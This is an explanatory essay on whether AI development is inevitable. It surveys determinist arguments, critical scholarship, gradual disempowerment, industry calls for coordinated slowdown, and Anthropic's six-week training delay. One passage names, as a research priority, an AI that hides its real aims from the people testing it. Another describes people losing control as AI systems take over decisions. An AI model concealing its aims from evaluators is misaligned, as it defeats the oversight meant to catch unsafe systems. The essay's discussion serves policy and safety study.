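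Barnett and colleagues first cite simultaneous invention as evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power needed for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

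These coincidences show that an invention seldom depends on one person. They are weaker evidence that people could not have collectively refused it, because hardly anyone was trying to stop the telephone. The examples also include only things that somebody did invent. Drago's counterexample in *Technocalvinism* is the wheel, which the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable animals to pull a cart, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow.

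The missing carts are evidence against the claim that every society follows the same sequence. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, because a society may ignore a useful device for centuries and still have it imposed from outside, as happened when the Spanish conquerors brought carts with them.

Barnett and colleagues also explain why countries have managed to restrict some technologies. They say that nuclear power was easy to limit because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply electricity at a similar cost. They consider technologies with no substitute the real test, and point to nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They argue that human cloning, an apparent exception, would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers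 quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

This is a serious argument and close to Dafoe's, but nuclear weapons are a less convincing example than they seem. Nine countries have them, while many others could build them and have not. South Africa made six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The weapons were built and still exist, as one would expect from the essay, but governments have greatly influenced who holds them and how many there are.

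Drago objects that the test is unfalsifiable, because one can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive enough. That goes slightly too far, since the essay would be wrong if every major power gave up, for fifty years, a technology that offered a large and immediate military advantage. But the essay doesn't specify how large or how quick an advantage has to be, so one can decide after the event which cases count.

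Drago's better objection concerns substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. But governments and investors funded wind and solar power before either was profitable, and both became cheap enough to compete. So whether a dangerous technology has a substitute can depend on what people chose to fund years earlier.

### Whether, when and in what form

The Mechanize essay conflates three claims: that AI able to replace human workers will come, that nobody can do much about when, and that it will take a particular form. The first is the easiest to defend. Many companies and several governments could build such systems, the rewards would be enormous, and preventing them would require everyone to refuse permanently. The claim still isn't certain, because the argument for it depends on humanity's ability to act together staying the same. The lords of sixteenth-century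 Japan could not have agreed to stop improving their guns, but their descendants lived under a government that made improving them unnecessary.

Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible. Drago believes that companies' choices have already brought general AI decades closer. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have earned it more, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. His estimate is hard to check, and the record of simultaneous invention suggests that another company might soon have done the same. Even so, a delay of a few years could matter a great deal to people trying to make these systems safe or prepare for the loss of jobs.

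The essay also moves from prediction to advice when it discusses timing. Mechanize says the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. But inevitability gives no reason to hurry. People who know that a river will flood can still use another year to build up its banks. Mechanize's work achieves much only if the date of automation matters, and in that case slowing down may be worth something too.

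The case for speed must therefore rest on the claim that automation will do more good than harm. The essay defends this claim briefly, citing great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, put the chance of wages falling below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three. Mechanize has argued elsewhere that redistribution would let most people live well without wages. Drago replies that people whose work nobody needs would have little power to demand redistribution.

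The essay bases its argument about form on cost. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues infer that systems that replace workers will eventually outcompete those that assist them in virtually every job. This may well be true where the buyer cares only about price and output, but it is less clear in medicine or the courts, where the law can require a human to make the decision.

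Drago would prefer AI that helps people do their jobs, including models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal only to that person. He has a stake in this, because Workshop Labs, the company he co-founded, is building such models. He wrote that assistants were already more useful than autonomous agents. That was fair in 2025, but agents have improved greatly since, so his case now depends more on the learning curve, the tendency of a technology to get cheaper as more people buy it. Assistants have more potential customers, so their makers may improve them faster. He thinks this could keep assistants competitive for a long time, perhaps forever. But he warns that if automation eliminates too many jobs first, consumers may no longer have the money to support that market, so he wants the work to start now.

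## What critical scholars and AI governance researchers conclude

Drago's proposal assumes that people can still influence what kind of AI arrives. Critical scholars of technology go further and argue that talk of inevitability helps drive AI forward. They point out that particular companies, investors and governments build AI for their own reasons. Calling the result inevitable hides those reasons, because few people ask why somebody chose to do what was going to happen anyway. People who accept the prediction prepare to adapt instead of refusing, so the builders meet less opposition and the prediction becomes more likely to come true. Winner described this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in 1998, and several recent writers have tried to show how it works for AI.

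### The "Project of AI" and its decoys

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) call the joint effort of financiers and technology companies to gain wealth and power by building AI systems the "Project of AI". The companies compete, but they also invest in one another and trade access to chips and data centres. Newcomers still depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing power and capital.

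Belief in inevitability helps this effort. Promoters can keep changing their predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, without giving up the promise. A risky investment starts to look necessary, and local opposition to a data centre looks like a temporary setback. The supposed race with China gives governments a reason to contribute money. Eventually so many companies have committed so much that AI becomes too big to fail, even if some of them collapse.

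Vertesi and colleagues call the inevitability story a decoy because it distracts critics from the growth of this network and can recruit them into it. They describe four other decoys: arguments about what AI really is, which jobs it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues do not assume he was sincere, and point out that established companies often benefit from rules they help write.

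Vertesi and colleagues want higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to loopholes that let investors hoard wealth. They also prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which governs how dominant companies deal with others, to its AI Act, which regulates the technology. These measures could change who owns AI and who profits from it, though Vertesi and colleagues don't show that the measures would stop anyone building it. They insist that the future is not inevitable, because the Project needs the public and its institutions to keep taking part. But they also argue that if one company were removed, the rest of the network would be free to reorganise.

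The idea of a decoy covers so much that it is hard to test. Even consulting the communities AI affects counts as helping the Project, so it is unclear what effective opposition would look like. Vertesi and colleagues also play down the technology, writing of a "sycophantic chatbot or sloppy video generator". A few months later, Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. If AI can do that, companies and governments have a reason to want it that doesn't depend on hype.

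### Warnings, robots and cats

The historian G. Pascal Zachary, who wrote the Technology and Society essay on whether AI is driving history, finds deterministic language even among politicians who want to protect people from AI. In October 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders released a video warning that AI could wipe out the working class. Zachary objects that Sanders describes AI as a force from outside society, which people can surround with "guardrails" but cannot design for their own purposes. Yet Sanders was not resigned to the harm he warned about, and called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich to fund health care for everyone. The critics can reply that these measures help people live with AI but don't prevent it.

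Zachary also describes how a warning can start a race. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling it. The United States built the bomb to get it before Germany, which never mounted a sustained effort. The episode fits the critics' argument, because the United States acted largely on the belief that it was in a race. It also fits Dafoe's theory, which allows for governments that adapt to competition they only expect.

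Zachary notes that lawmakers have yet to test what would slow AI, and he worries that the technology may change too quickly for protective measures to keep up. He doesn't claim that anyone can stop it. He ends by asking his colleagues to return to Winner, who complained about 25 years ago that constructivist ideas helped scholars reconstruct past choices but were "distinctly impotent" for present ones. Zachary suggests engaging with deterministic analysis to study the limits that technical systems impose, which is close to what Dafoe wanted in 2015.

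*Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026), a companion piece to Zachary's essay, argues that determinism is useful to the powerful, because it presents their choices as inevitable, and a "trap" for everyone else, who can then only adapt. As a remedy, it proposes technodiversity, the philosopher Yuk Hui's term for deliberately developing several kinds of technology suited to different places and values. In one example, artists had a robotic arm built for an assembly line play with a cat. Another example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put efficiency and access ahead of scale.

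These examples show that AI can take different forms, but not that people can refuse it. The cat's robot exists because industry had already developed robotic arms, and the artists did nothing to reduce the number of those arms on assembly lines. DeepSeek is better evidence for the competition argument, since a company outside the leading group found a cheaper way to pursue much the same goal.

### Dafoe's reply

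In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe summarised the critics' case fairly. He said they think that describing AGI as something that is simply coming "deprives citizens of agency to reimagine what it could be". He replied that people who want to shape history should not work from a "naive model of what's possible". They waste their effort if they push where competition pushes back equally hard, and would do better to find the places where a push has a lasting effect.

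Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, advises on policy and plans for AGI. The company is trying to build AGI and would benefit if the public thought opposition was useless, so his advice should be treated with caution. But he published his theory in 2015, years before he joined. His reason for joining is also slightly at odds with determinism. He said that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and that he could advise DeepMind's leaders better from inside. Both views can be right if competition leaves more room for choice at some times than at others, but then it is important to recognise those times.

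The critics' best answer is that a model of which technological trends are hard to change can make them harder to change, by discouraging people from trying. This happened in MacKenzie's study, where opponents of missile accuracy kept quiet. If campaigners never attempt what a theorist expects to fail, nobody learns whether the theorist was right, so an accurate model has to draw partly on attempts that looked unpromising. This doesn't refute Dafoe, because campaigners can also lose years fighting something they had no chance of changing.

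### Losing influence without a decision

Some governance researchers draw a bleaker conclusion from the competition argument than the critics do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI seized power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to competitors that replace theirs, and a government that insists on slow human decisions will fall behind its rivals.

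Each decision to replace a person with AI makes sense to whoever makes it, but people whose work nobody needs have less bargaining power. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence legislation, which may make it easier to replace more people. Vertesi and colleagues fear that a small elite will gain control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the elite may lose control too, because an owner who keeps overruling a more capable AI will do worse than one who lets it decide.

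Nobody has observed this whole process. Oil states offer a partial comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue and need their citizens' taxes less. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. But Norway was a secure democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive. Norway still needed its workers, though, so the comparison is imperfect.

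### Changing the rules of competition

If competition is the problem, countries could agree to change its rules. Dafoe thinks global coordination may matter even more than aligning AI, which means making it behave as its developers intend. He argues that countries that coordinated could limit AI to the uses they knew were safe, even if developers had solved only 90% of the alignment problem. Without coordination, great powers could still use perfectly aligned AI to fight one another.

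Many people inside the AI companies now say something similar. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and progress too fast for anyone to control. The 1,386 signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, called the task a "giant collective action problem" in his newsletter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each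 side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

The signatories are a minority of staff, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), though Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Vertesi and colleagues would probably see the statement as both a safety decoy and a regulatory one. When Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, complained that the July statement was too soft about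 the danger.

Even so, the statement supports the critics' point that beliefs affect what is possible. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became substantially more hopeful about humanity's choices, largely because of the statement. Kokotajlo had learned how many insiders wanted the option of slowing the technology, though it was no easier to control than the week before.

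Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help. In June 2026 Felstead warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. He wants US antitrust policy to allow such agreements, whereas Vertesi and colleagues want stricter enforcement. A government could do both by breaking up concentrated ownership and permitting a narrow agreement under public supervision. But breaking up the large companies might also increase the number of competitors that would have to agree.

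### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development means trying to get protective technologies ready before dangerous ones, as when a vaccine is available before an outbreak. Dafoe calls the idea very important and says the whole field of AGI safety rests on it, but he gives several reasons to doubt that people can often do it deliberately.

Somebody first has to find two technical paths that would both work. Even one is hard to find, and companies are already searching because the answer could make them rich. The path also has to be one that others would neglect. Then somebody has to predict which would turn out better, including the effects of all the later technologies each would lead to. People are bad at foreseeing even the direct effects of an invention.

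Dafoe also suspects that the market would supply much of the safety work anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers worried about AGI helped to develop the method, and it became one of the main ways to make chatbots useful. Dafoe suggests that it might still have arrived without them, two years later, because an assistant that doesn't do what customers ask is a bad product. Wiblin also objected that the researchers may have sped up the technology they feared.

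The two years are a guess, and Dafoe still considers safety research a good investment. He recommends working on problems that companies won't have a commercial reason to solve in time, such as an AI that hides its real aims from the people testing it. Wiblin pointed out that alignment avoids some of the difficulty because almost everybody wants AI to do what its operators ask, so nobody has to choose between two unfamiliar paths. Technodiversity lacks that advantage, and Tudge and Schmitt would need to find other kinds of AI that work, reflect better values and can spread without the backing of the companies they criticise.

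### A six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small test of what one company can do alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

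The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. Its model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is about one day of delay for every two or three weeks that the training run waited, while Anthropic's other research continued.

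Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make AI more capable. Lifland's group expects this to achieve more if the company continues it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its estimate is not independent support for the group's figures.

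People who stress competition can say that even a company that publicly wants to slow down gave up only six weeks, which gained the world an estimated two or three days. But that estimate doesn't show that rivals cancelled out Anthropic's restraint. It may mainly reflect how little of its work Anthropic stopped. Critics can reply that since the company was able to change the original start date, that date was a choice too. They can also call the delay a safety decoy that requires little sacrifice from Anthropic and improves its reputation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

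Amodei's position combines parts of both views, because he treats how people build AI as much more open than whether they build it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risks depend heavily on what developers and societies choose. He also says that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

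Lifland's group takes the competition with China just as seriously, but argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown, whereas Mechanize used a similar picture of competition to argue for hurrying. The group believes that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. It would have the United States resume only if China were determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

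### Disputes about facts and about a word

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts from the main camps and find determinism in all of them. People who fear that AI will destroy humanity tend to treat AGI as a coming catastrophe, while accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, treat progress as a force to unleash. Critical scholars who focus on present harms can make it sound as though AI must reproduce existing inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such stories narrow the choices that governments consider, and they recommend more pragmatic regulation.

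Their comparison uses texts they selected as representative, so it can't show how common these beliefs are. It fits Vertesi and colleagues, who write that "the game is rigged" and describe a network that re-forms around every obstacle. It fits *Pacing the Frontier* less well, because the signatories fear where AI is heading but ask for the means to change its speed.

Part of the disagreement between the critics and the governance researchers is about facts. Vertesi and colleagues suspect that companies exaggerate their rivalry because it makes employees work harder and raises market values. Dafoe and the signatories think a company that holds back would fall behind. Researchers could get some evidence by tracking whether Anthropic's delay causes it to lose customers, staff or investors to its rivals. Whether governments can regulate the competition is also a factual question, which depends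 on whether the United States and China could each check that the other had slowed down. The signatories say the tools needed for this don't yet exist.

Calling AI "inevitable" can discourage people or rouse them, whether or not the prediction is true. The missile opponents MacKenzie described fell silent, whereas Sanders proposed reforms. Vertesi and colleagues argue that describing AI as inevitable weakens resistance, but they don't measure this effect. Researchers could test for it by giving half of a large random sample an article that describes AI as inevitable and the rest a neutral one, then asking everyone whether they would support a pause or oppose a local data centre. If both groups gave the same answers, the critics would have less reason to think that the word discourages the public, though it might still influence investors and governments.
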